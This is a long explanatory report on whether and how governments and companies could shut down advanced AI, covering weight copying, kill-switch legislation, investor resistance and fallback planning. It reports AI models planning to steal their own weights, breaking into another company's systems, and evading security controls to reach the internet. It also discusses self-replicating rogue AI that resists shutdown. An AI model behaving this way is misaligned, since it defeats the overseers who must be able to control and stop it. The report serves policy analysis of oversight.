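The pathways also affect one another. According to Barnett, eight of the other fourteen could lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. They include untracked chips, better training methods and geopolitical upheaval. He thinks dependence would make the effects of such a model worse, but he doesn't include it in the eight.

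### Why a model is easier to prevent than to take back

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, but running a copy takes only a few. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a relatively small number of large data centres, so governments could plausibly find and monitor the places where anyone could train such a model. To stop people running one, they would have to monitor far smaller groups of chips.

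The weights are also small enough to move easily. Those of the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A private model exists in many copies too, because developers normally train it on many chips at once and save its weights repeatedly during training. A company might delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

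This matters more for agreements between countries than for an emergency at one company. If a developer trains a dangerous model and keeps the weights secure, it can still turn the model off. But suppose the United States and China agreed that each would destroy such a model. Neither could be sure the other had done so, and both would have a reason to keep a copy. Developing the model would have made a joint shutdown harder, even though each country would still be technically able to shut down its own systems.

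A developer also loses control of a model if it publishes the weights or somebody steals them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists four abilities that are "lost permanently" when a developer publishes the weights: watching for misuse, controlling who has access, improving the safeguards on every copy and withdrawing the model. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, points out that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

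Better training methods cause a different problem, which arises even if nobody releases anything. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If progress continued, eight chips could do the same training in the same time after eight or nine years at the slower rate, or a little over two years at the faster rate. Limits on training would then be very hard to enforce, since eight chips can fit in a single server. Governments could slow the research that produces these methods, but they couldn't withdraw methods that had already been published.

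### How long a capability stays within recall

When a company withdraws a private model, people lose its abilities only if no open-weight model can match it. The time open-weight models take to catch up with private ones therefore roughly indicates how long a new capability can still be withdrawn.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap. For each major open model, it compares the date the weights came out with the release date of the first publicly available private model that scored at least as well on an index combining many tests. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first model to reach the same score. During those 64 days, the companies with private models could still have withdrawn public access to that level of general ability.

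Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind when their weights came out. Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from a US company, was 175 days behind when it appeared on 1 December.

When the US government had Claude Fable 5 withdrawn in June, no open-weight model was as good. Kimi K3.1 Pro now scores higher on Raschka's index than Fable 5 did. Since 4 November at the latest, a similar order could still have taken Fable 5 from Anthropic's customers, but anyone with suitable computers could have run a model with at least as much general ability.

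Other estimates of the gap range from four to eight months. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an eight-month gap, based on CAISI's tests of a single Chinese model in April.

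The gap also varies by ability. For hacking, AISI found that the leading open-weight models it tested performed like private models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap towards the upper end of AISI's four-to-seven-month range.

A model can also have an ability without being reliable at it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, completed it in one attempt out of ten, while the best private models succeeded in six or seven. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack. Still, if one success in ten is enough to do serious harm, Moonshot made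 a dangerous ability impossible to withdraw when it published Kimi K3's weights, but if attackers need a dependable model, that had not yet happened.

### Who can run a published model

Most people who download a large model can't use it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that running them requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Mozilla recommends 64 or more. The best open-weight model that fits on one chip scored 23 points below the top score on an index where the leaders were in the low sixties.

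However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer chips match the frontier within a year or less. If that still holds, people lose control of a capability in stages. At first, only the developer can run a model that has it. A few months later, anyone with an expensive server can, and some time after that, so can people with a powerful home computer.

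During the middle stage, a government could still stop most use of a model by ordering the large data centres in its territory not to run it, but it couldn't be sure of stopping all use. That might be enough if the danger grew with the number of users, as with a model that helped people commit fraud, but it would achieve much less if a single copy could cause a catastrophe.

### Systems that might resist being turned off

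So far, people have done the copying. Barnett also considers future systems that could obtain computing power, copy themselves and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Some might spread widely without being able to do much harm. He thinks a catastrophically dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down if it got loose. The OpenAI research models that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 showed some of the relevant skills, but they didn't spread around the world.

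*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, examines three extreme measures the United States could take alone, at short notice, against an AI system that had spread worldwide and threatened an imminent catastrophe. The first is to set off nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work, and other countries might take it for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The second is to shut down the internet, which would disrupt essential services and probably leave some connections working. The third is to release specialised AI programs to remove the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. These programs are speculative and might themselves get out of control.

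Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against such a system, that countries should coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. His study leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre. These would do far less damage and might be enough if someone noticed the problem before the system spread.

The measures Vermeer examined would be ruinous even if nobody used the AI they were meant to stop, because people depend on electricity and the internet. The earlier model put the loss from a shutdown close to zero when almost no output was produced using AI, so it would greatly underestimate the loss from shutting down a system that had escaped.

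### How closely this route follows capability

Businesses may take years to adopt a new capability and years more to lose their other ways of working, whereas open-weight developers have recently taken two to eight months to catch up with the leading models. If a capability arrived a year earlier and that gap stayed the same, its release as open weights, which can't be recalled, would also come a year earlier. Copying therefore follows the timing of capability gains much more closely than dependence does.

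The gap could change, and its length probably depends on why the capability came early. If the cause was a better method, other developers could learn it and catch up just as fast. If the leading company bought far more chips, developers with fewer chips might take longer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Private developers have also become better at preventing distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. These changes could widen the gap to about nine months, from between three and six. Governments would then have a few more months in which they could still withdraw a capability.

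Whether a model's weights become public also depends on what its developer does. If every capable developer kept its weights private and secure, governments could, for years to come, still order the companies to withdraw a capability. Developers can also weaken a model's most dangerous abilities before publishing it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing data related to hacking from its training data. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions. It still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

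This kind of restraint gains time only if every developer shows it, because a capability can no longer be recalled once one company publishes a model that has it. The more companies there are that can build such a model, the more likely it is that one of them will publish it. Governments could set rules for all the companies in their territory. In October 2026 China issued a draft proposal to restrict exports of some AI hacking tools.

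Good security can also delay the point at which a model can no longer be withdrawn. If a thief copied a private model on the day it was finished, there would be no delay. The theft might not become public, so officials could believe they could still withdraw the model when they no longer could.

Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the real gaps may be longer than his figures suggest. A company that delays its announcement gives rivals less to imitate, but the model already exists, and from then on nobody can verify that every copy is gone. Barnett warns that a company could even train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed, so he wants developers to have to report their models' capabilities to governments.

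### Whether anyone would notice the point of no return

Barnett thinks governments will get no clear sign when they lose the option to restrain AI. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself. A model's abilities are also unknown until it is trained. Governments might learn where the limit was only after passing it, so he advises them to act early.

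He may be too pessimistic about release, which usually happens on a known date. Moonshot announced in advance when it would publish Kimi K3's weights, and the British and American testers published their first results four days before that date. It was still uncertain how dangerous the model was. Tests can reduce that uncertainty but can't remove it, because people often find new uses for a model after its release. The testers also had no power to make Moonshot, a Chinese company, delay the release.

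Barnett assumes that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous, but his definition of a dangerous model also includes any model that could substantially help to develop a catastrophically dangerous one. Agents already do much of the work in OpenAI's research organisation, though this may not count as substantial help because they rarely do the high-level planning. If it does count, the world has already passed one of the points that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse, yet governments can still restrict AI in many ways. This supports his claim that the limit is hard to see, but it also suggests that crossing it may be less final than "point of no return" implies. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, raises the possibility that a gradual loss of influence began years ago.

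Whether the loss is final also depends on how much certainty a government wants. Barnett acknowledges that his measures are less useful to governments that would accept much lower assurance, and therefore less safety. Once a model's weights leaked, a government could no longer be sure that no copy was running anywhere, but it might still be able to keep the model out of large data centres for years.

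## Who could order a shutdown and who would resist it

Some shutdowns would be technically possible and would do less harm than they prevented, but still wouldn't happen. Whoever has to give the order will probably hear far more from the people who would lose from it than from the people it would protect.

### Why the order comes late

Steve Newman, a software engineer, argues in *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a late 2023 post on his blog Second Thoughts, that the losses from a shutdown are certain and fall on identifiable people, such as customers, shareholders and employees. The benefit is spread over everyone on Earth, each of whom avoids an unknown chance of an unknown disaster. Whoever can order the shutdown also works among people who rely on the system and already knows the reasons to keep it running, whereas the reason to stop it is new, confusing and easy to discount.

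A successful shutdown also leaves no proof that it was necessary. In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger despite warnings about the cold, and everyone aboard died. Newman points out that if managers had postponed the launch, there would have been no explosion to prove them right.

Waiting a little longer nearly always looks reasonable, because the next test or forecast might resolve the uncertainty. In 2005, the mayor of New Orleans didn't order a mandatory evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived, and more than 70,000 people didn't get out. In 2022, NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have delayed the mission. By the time the danger was clear, it was too late to move it. The rocket survived and left for the Moon a few days later. Gambles like this often succeed, which makes the next one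 easier to justify.

Delay matters more while dependence is growing. In one case from the earlier model, people had only about five months to act after recognising the harm. Two three-month postponements would use up all of that time.

Newman would give the decision to shut down AI to an independent group, probably a government body, with clear criteria set in advance. He compares this group to the range safety officer who decides whether to destroy a failed rocket. That officer has an easier job, since a rocket that has left its course is plainly failing and would be lost anyway. Newman accepts that clear criteria for AI will be hard to write.

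### The OpenAI board in 2023

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within a week. Newman sees this as an example of what could happen to a shutdown order, because the board had the authority and used it, then gave way under pressure. Senior employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. They were about to sell shares in a deal that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion, and the deal would have collapsed without him.

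One reader commented on the post that Newman had it backwards. People first assumed that Altman must have done something bad, the reader argued, and turned against the board only when it gave no real reason. On this view, a shutdown would hold if the people who ordered it could explain why. Newman's own account partly supports this view. He says the board never gave a compelling explanation, and that it acted hastily and in secret because some members feared that another might change his mind.

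The reply is probably right about OpenAI, but it isn't very reassuring about AI in general. The evidence that a model is dangerous may be a test result that experts dispute, and officials may have to act before they can explain the result well. The comparison is also loose, because nobody turned off ChatGPT or any other model.

Real shutdowns are better and more encouraging evidence. Despite complaints, Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the US export-control directive against Claude Fable 5 both lasted until the authorities agreed to end them. Neither authority sold the product, which fits Newman's argument that the company shouldn't make the shutdown decision. But users had substitutes, so these cases don't show whether an authority would keep a shutdown in place if it did serious damage.

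### How companies have responded to warning signs

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. On the book's website, in *Can we just pull the plug?*, they say that companies have repeatedly observed AI systems planning to steal their own weights but did not take the models offline. They say the companies explained each incident away by claiming that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or had misbehaved only because the test was contrived. Yudkowsky and Soares add that it is hard to get companies to turn off their own revenue.

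Those explanations may sometimes be correct. Testers deliberately tempt models to misbehave, and a company that withdrew a model after every bad result might have no models left to sell. But the people who judge an incident's severity would often lose revenue if the model were withdrawn. The excuse that a model is too incompetent to do harm also gets weaker as models improve. OpenAI's models were competent enough to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. By early August, Anthropic's and Meta's models had also hacked other companies during security tests, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

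Companies do turn off systems that cause public embarrassment and earn little. In 2016 Microsoft turned off Tay, an experimental chatbot, 16 hours after releasing it, because Twitter users had learned to make it produce offensive messages. Newman recounts that Microsoft accidentally turned it back on a week later. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model was more costly, but it didn't take any existing model away from customers.

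### What a US shutdown law would allow

In June 2026 the US government had to use export law to get Fable 5 withdrawn, because no law was designed for the purpose. The following month, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's office calls using export law this way awkward and says that nothing currently requires developers to keep a working means of intervention (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

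The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The department would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour by an AI that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include cases, even without any injury, in which an AI sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its abilities or actions from people monitoring it, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

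These definitions may leave out the two events that prompted the bill. They exclude anything that happens during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether they would cover the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The weakness in Fable 5's safeguards that led to its suspension does not clearly fit the definitions either. An official with a worrying test result might therefore have to wait for something to go wrong before acting.

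A company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, and could later go to court, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The fine for disobeying would be up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a company with one very successful model might lose less by paying the fine than by turning the model off. The bill would also let the Attorney General sue, and the threat of a court order would probably matter more than the fine. Lieu says the bill as written would not affect open-weight models.

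The US House bill would also require the department, when it writes the rules, to consider the risk of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would similarly have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut down all the copies they controlled, and to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when they did so.

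Such clauses are sensible, because abruptly turning off an AI that helped run a power grid could kill people. But they also make dependence on the AI a factor in the legal decision. The federal bill would require a shutdown order to be proportionate to the incident, so the more hospitals and power companies relied on a model, the easier it would be for its owner to argue that shutting it down was disproportionate.

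Newsom has since become more interested in a kill switch. On 18 September 2026, he ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch as one option, according to The Indian Express (2026). His order did not give anyone the power to shut anything down.

### The other bills and their prospects

Three other federal proposals would put the decision in different hands.

| Bill | Who could act | What they could do | Latest known stage |
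|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Order a company to slow or shut down a system | In a House committee on 26 November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Use a kill switch that the law would require | Senate refused to fast-track it on 16 September; a House bill of the same name followed on 24 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations using agents | Find agents and revoke their access, following national standards | Sponsors announced it on 9 September |
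| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Suspend or restrict a company's AI development | Introduced in the House in July |

The Emergency Button bill leaves the decision with the people Newman expects to be most reluctant. Its Senate sponsor, John Kennedy, asked for unanimous consent, so a single senator could block it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul objected because AI will be used throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, and Kennedy replied that another study would mean more delay. Widespread use of AI has therefore already become an argument against being able to turn it off, although no one has yet proposed doing so.

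The Stop Rogue AI Act addresses a smaller and more common problem. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), says most organisations can't reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are running on their networks or who built them. Even a manager with full authority can't stop an agent that nobody has noticed. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The bill would require federal agencies and their contractors to build in such controls, but would only provide guidance to other organisations.

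The FRONTIER Act might allow the earliest action. It would let the government intervene if a company's conduct posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But this power applies to development, and stopping development wouldn't necessarily take existing models away from users.

None of the four had become law by early December 2026. Lieu wants a vote on his bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If he doesn't get one, he will be in a stronger position afterwards, because Democrats won both houses in November and made him their fourth most senior member in the House. But President Trump threatened before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes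 two thirds of each house, which would require many Republican votes. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks that bipartisan interest could create openings, but that divided government makes the timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

The public seems to favour such a law. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI. The poll measured support for having that ability, and people might answer differently if asked whether they would give up AI at work for a month.

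### Why the UK government refused

In September 2026 the UK government rejected a call from members of Parliament for a legal power to shut down AI in an emergency. Hale reports that the Cabinet Office told the BBC it "cannot simply turn AI off". It said that if Britain blocked access to a model or shut down the infrastructure it ran on, someone could still develop and host the same model elsewhere. Earlier that month, Lord Clement-Jones had warned that British regulators and security services had no specific legal means to compel a shutdown quickly.

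The government's reason would be just as good if nobody in Britain depended on AI. It is convincing for models that run abroad, but a British order could still stop an agent running in a British data centre from damaging a hospital's computers. The government could have accepted that narrow power and still rejected a general off switch.

Refusing the power to order shutdowns doesn't protect Britain from shutdowns ordered by other governments. When the US government acted against Fable 5 in June, British customers lost access to it along with everyone else.

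### Investors who have paid for future capability

Investors may resist a shutdown long before the rest of the economy depends on AI, because they have put money into what they expect AI to do later. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in its securities filing of 2 November 2026. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. The commitments make sense only if sales keep growing, which probably requires much more capable models. If a government suspended the company's models, its revenue would stop at once, but it would still have to pay many of its bills unless its contracts let it cancel.

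Borrowing spreads this exposure to people who have nothing to do with AI. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. A pension fund that owned these bonds could lose money in a shutdown even if none of its staff had ever used AI. In late November the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, so trouble at one company can quickly spread to another. The earlier model of shutdown costs leaves out investors' losses, but because of them a shutdown could cause a financial crisis even while very little work depended on AI.

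The size of the losses would depend on what was shut down and for how long. Suspending one model for a few weeks shouldn't stop a large cloud company from paying its bondholders, though a permanent ban on frontier AI might. Governments also have better remedies for financial losses than for lost work, because a central bank can lend money to a bank within hours but can't supply a hospital with trained staff.

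The investors' stake depends on the capability they expect, so it can change separately from actual capability. If they expect an AI that can do most office work by 2028, they may have financed the data centres for it by 2026. The political resistance they create would then come before the AI, and getting the AI a year early might add little to that resistance. If they lost confidence, their stake would shrink even while the models kept improving. The Bank of England said that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures after recent falls, and depended on AI delivering the expected profits. A crash might weaken the financial objection to a shutdown, because investors would already have taken much of the loss. It might also make a government desperate to protect what was left.

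These concerns already seem to influence people who could order a shutdown. Trump sees the AI industry as an engine of the American stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). When the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development in September, he replied that strong regulation would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN.

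### What AI companies lobby for

AI companies don't all want the same rules. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's bill, while Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slower pace. The Indian Express reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips they all use, opposed the call.

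Someone can support a slowdown without agreeing to let others order one. The same month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. According to AP, the accord was voluntary and relied largely on measures such as internal and external audits, though it left room for later regulation.

The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. AI was still an issue in the midterms. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local or state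 measures restricting data centres.

Some companies would profit from better shutdown controls. GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell services based on the internet's domain name system (DNS), support the Stop Rogue AI Act. Gottheimer's office quotes an Infoblox executive praising the bill for encouraging DNS-based ways to find AI agents.

Others think a kill switch would help AI companies sell more. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports Lieu's bill, argues that cars can go fast because they have brakes, and that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in riskier markets. Gary Barlet of Illumio told ITPro that clear safeguards can make organisations more willing to invest in AI. If they are right, a law that made shutdown legally easier could also make it more disruptive, because organisations that trusted the safeguards would rely on AI for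 more of their work.

### People who don't want to lose a model

A model can also have defenders with little money at stake. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many users preferred GPT-4o's warmer tone, and some compared losing it to losing a friend. OpenAI said the next day that it would restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

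Oliver Sourbut warned about this kind of emotional dependence in 2023. The users were defending the weaker model, so attachment doesn't necessarily grow with capability. A model's harms may come from the same qualities that make people attached to it. By late 2025, several families had sued OpenAI over suicides that they blamed partly on GPT-4o's tendency to please and affirm its users.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. Users protested again, but this time the company kept to its decision. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, though that could have been several hundred thousand people. By then users had had six months to switch to newer models, and OpenAI had added options for a warmer style. In an emergency, a company might have to withdraw its newest and most popular model overnight, before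 users had begun to switch.

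## Whether preparation can keep shutdown affordable

An organisation can prepare to lose AI by keeping people who know how to do the job, holding on to an older AI model, or signing a contract with a second supplier. If enough organisations did this, dependence would grow more slowly than use, and the last date for a feasible shutdown would depend on their choices as well as on what AI can do. In the simple model, halving the share of work with no fallback delayed that date by about a year. But fallbacks cost money even when nothing goes wrong, and some make one kind of shutdown easier and another harder.

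### What fallbacks cost and who pays

Keeping staff in practice at working without AI costs little while AI only speeds them up. Suppose AI makes a claims department 20% more productive, and everyone works without it for one day a month. They get about 17% less done that day, so the department loses about 0.8% of its output over the month. The employer bears that cost and probably passes some of it on to customers.

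If better AI lets each person do the work of ten, a practice day loses 90% of that day's output, or about 4% of the month's. In a shutdown, even well-practised staff could handle only a tenth of the claims, and the department would need nine spare people for each person at work to cover the rest. Capability therefore affects how expensive this fallback is, even though the department chooses whether to keep it.

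However, a fallback doesn't have to cover everything. In May 2021 Ireland's public health service was hit by ransomware, which criminals use to encrypt an organisation's data and demand payment. The service relied on its computers, but its managers turned them all off overnight to contain the attack because leaving them on looked worse. Staff went back to pen and paper. Hospitals kept treating emergencies but cancelled large numbers of outpatient appointments, and restoring the systems took about four months.

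Older models are probably the cheapest fallback. Storing their weights costs almost nothing, and if a supplier withdraws its newest model, the chips that ran it can run an older one. The supplier mainly has to maintain the old software, and customers have to check occasionally that their products still work with the older model. A customer that doesn't trust its supplier to do this can keep an open-weight model on its own servers, but in a general shutdown a government would have to find that copy too.

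A customer with several suppliers pays to adapt and test its software for each. The Pentagon accepted this expense after its trouble with Claude, and ITPro reports similar advice for businesses, starting with an inventory of the AI models they use and what depends on them. The switch also has to be quick. Payment Expert (2025) quotes a Bank of England committee's warning that reliance on a few providers could endanger the financial system if firms can't "migrate rapidly to alternative providers". The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a workshop's view that trouble could spread between firms within minutes of an outage at an AI provider. A second contract that takes a week to activate wouldn't prevent that. The second supplier might also be short of chips, because the first one's other customers would all be switching on the same day.

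Organisations can find out whether a fallback works by turning the AI off for a day. Netflix has done something similar for years with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down the company's servers during working hours, so that its engineers have to build services that survive the loss. A rehearsal reduces output somewhat and annoys some customers, but it can reveal dependence that managers didn't know about, such as a payroll firm's inability to check payslips without AI. A one-day test won't show what goes wrong in the third week, when the postponed work has piled up.

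The remaining measure is to keep AI out of some critical functions, or to let it advise but not act. This needs no spare staff, but people give up whatever the AI would have done better. If a hospital refuses an AI that reads scans more accurately than its doctors, the doctors will miss some diagnoses the AI would have caught. A narrower limit sacrifices much less. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, recommends that organisations be able to revoke one agent's credentials and its access to one database while everything else keeps running. The most common kind of shutdown would then cause little disruption, but this doesn't help customers if the model itself has to be turned off.

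### Rules that already require fallbacks

European banks already have to plan for losing their technology suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (2022), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business. They must identify alternatives and test their exit plans. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) also requires a documented exit plan for each contract that supports a critical or important function. British rules are similar. Capco (2022) summarises them as requiring an exit strategy to cover both planned exits and "stressed" ones, in which the supplier fails or becomes unavailable.

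Banks were far from meeting this standard shortly before the European act applied. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) analyses contracts that the largest euro-area banks had at the end of 2023. Of the critical functions these banks outsourced, 82% were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80% a year earlier. Of those hard-to-move functions, 95% would also have been difficult or impossible to bring back in-house, so the banks had no easy alternative for about 78% of their critical outsourced functions. Half of their outsourcing spending went to 30 suppliers.

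Supervisors had been asking for exit plans before the act, yet in 2024 the ECB reported that more than 10% of contracts for critical functions broke the rules, and that 60% of those contracts had not been audited in the previous three years. The act may have improved matters since, but Management Solutions' *Supervisory Priorities for 2026* reports that the ECB's 2025 review still found shortcomings in outsourcing and business continuity. In Britain, the technology trade association techUK (2026) says that most organisations have exit plans but far fewer can show that the plans work under real stress. All these findings are about technology suppliers in general. AI may be easier to replace than a bank's core software, since many firms use it only for minor tasks, but that could change quickly.

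Airlines have a more demanding system. In the United States, captains have to pass a flying check or train in a simulator about every six months, and they practise emergencies that most of them will never meet. The Federal Aviation Administration has closed many of its old radio beacons but keeps a minimum network so that pilots who lose satellite navigation can still reach an airport. Airlines pay for the training, and taxpayers and passengers pay for the beacons. A pilot who fails the check can't fly until passing it, whereas a bank with a poor exit plan usually stays open. Even so, pilots who rely on automation get worse at diagnosing faults, so regular testing protects some skills better than others.

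Regulators are starting to apply the same approach to AI. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* describes proposed guidelines that would have financial firms develop contingency plans for their high-risk uses of AI. Britain can designate suppliers as critical to the financial system and supervise them directly. However, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April a parliamentary committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to designate major AI and cloud companies before the end of the year. Designation would help with only part of the problem. The trade body UK Finance points out that a precautionary shutdown of one shared service could disrupt several firms at once, even if each firm's own plan looked sound.

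### Stopping training while existing models keep running

Governments could avoid most of the immediate damage by halting the training of more capable models and leaving existing ones alone. Hospitals and banks could keep using the systems they already have. Barnett prefers this approach partly because it would reduce political resistance as well as economic losses. Investors who have paid for future capability would still lose money.

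A training halt needs preparation too. If inspectors can't tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one, suspicious governments may insist on switching off the chips, so everyone would lose the existing models as well. Barnett therefore wants governments to pay for research on chip monitoring now. He also suggests building location tracking into new chips and encouraging small customers to rent computing power over the internet instead of buying chips. These steps would cost relatively little today. Even with good monitoring, a halt longer than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research, to stop better training methods from undermining it.

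AI companies have recently tried much smaller delays. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI) reports that he called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory.

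Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading in a new share is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors would punish even a short delay.

Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run probably won't slow AI down much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models how AI research might speed up as AI does more of it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the group estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so its staff and their AI agents can keep finding improvements. Getting a capability three days later would hardly change when people come to depend on it.

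Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects waiting periods to matter more than the training delay if companies keep to them as AI research speeds up. Waiting 14 days after each model would delay the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, and waiting 60 to 90 days would delay it by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and got similar results for superintelligence, with a 14-day wait delaying it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Programmers lost so little when Fable 5 disappeared for the same reason.

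These estimates all come from one model with wide uncertainty, and they measure weak restrictions, so they don't show that a real halt would achieve little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Lifland also wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China.

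Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He does not cite dependence on the next model, and nobody can depend on a model before it exists.

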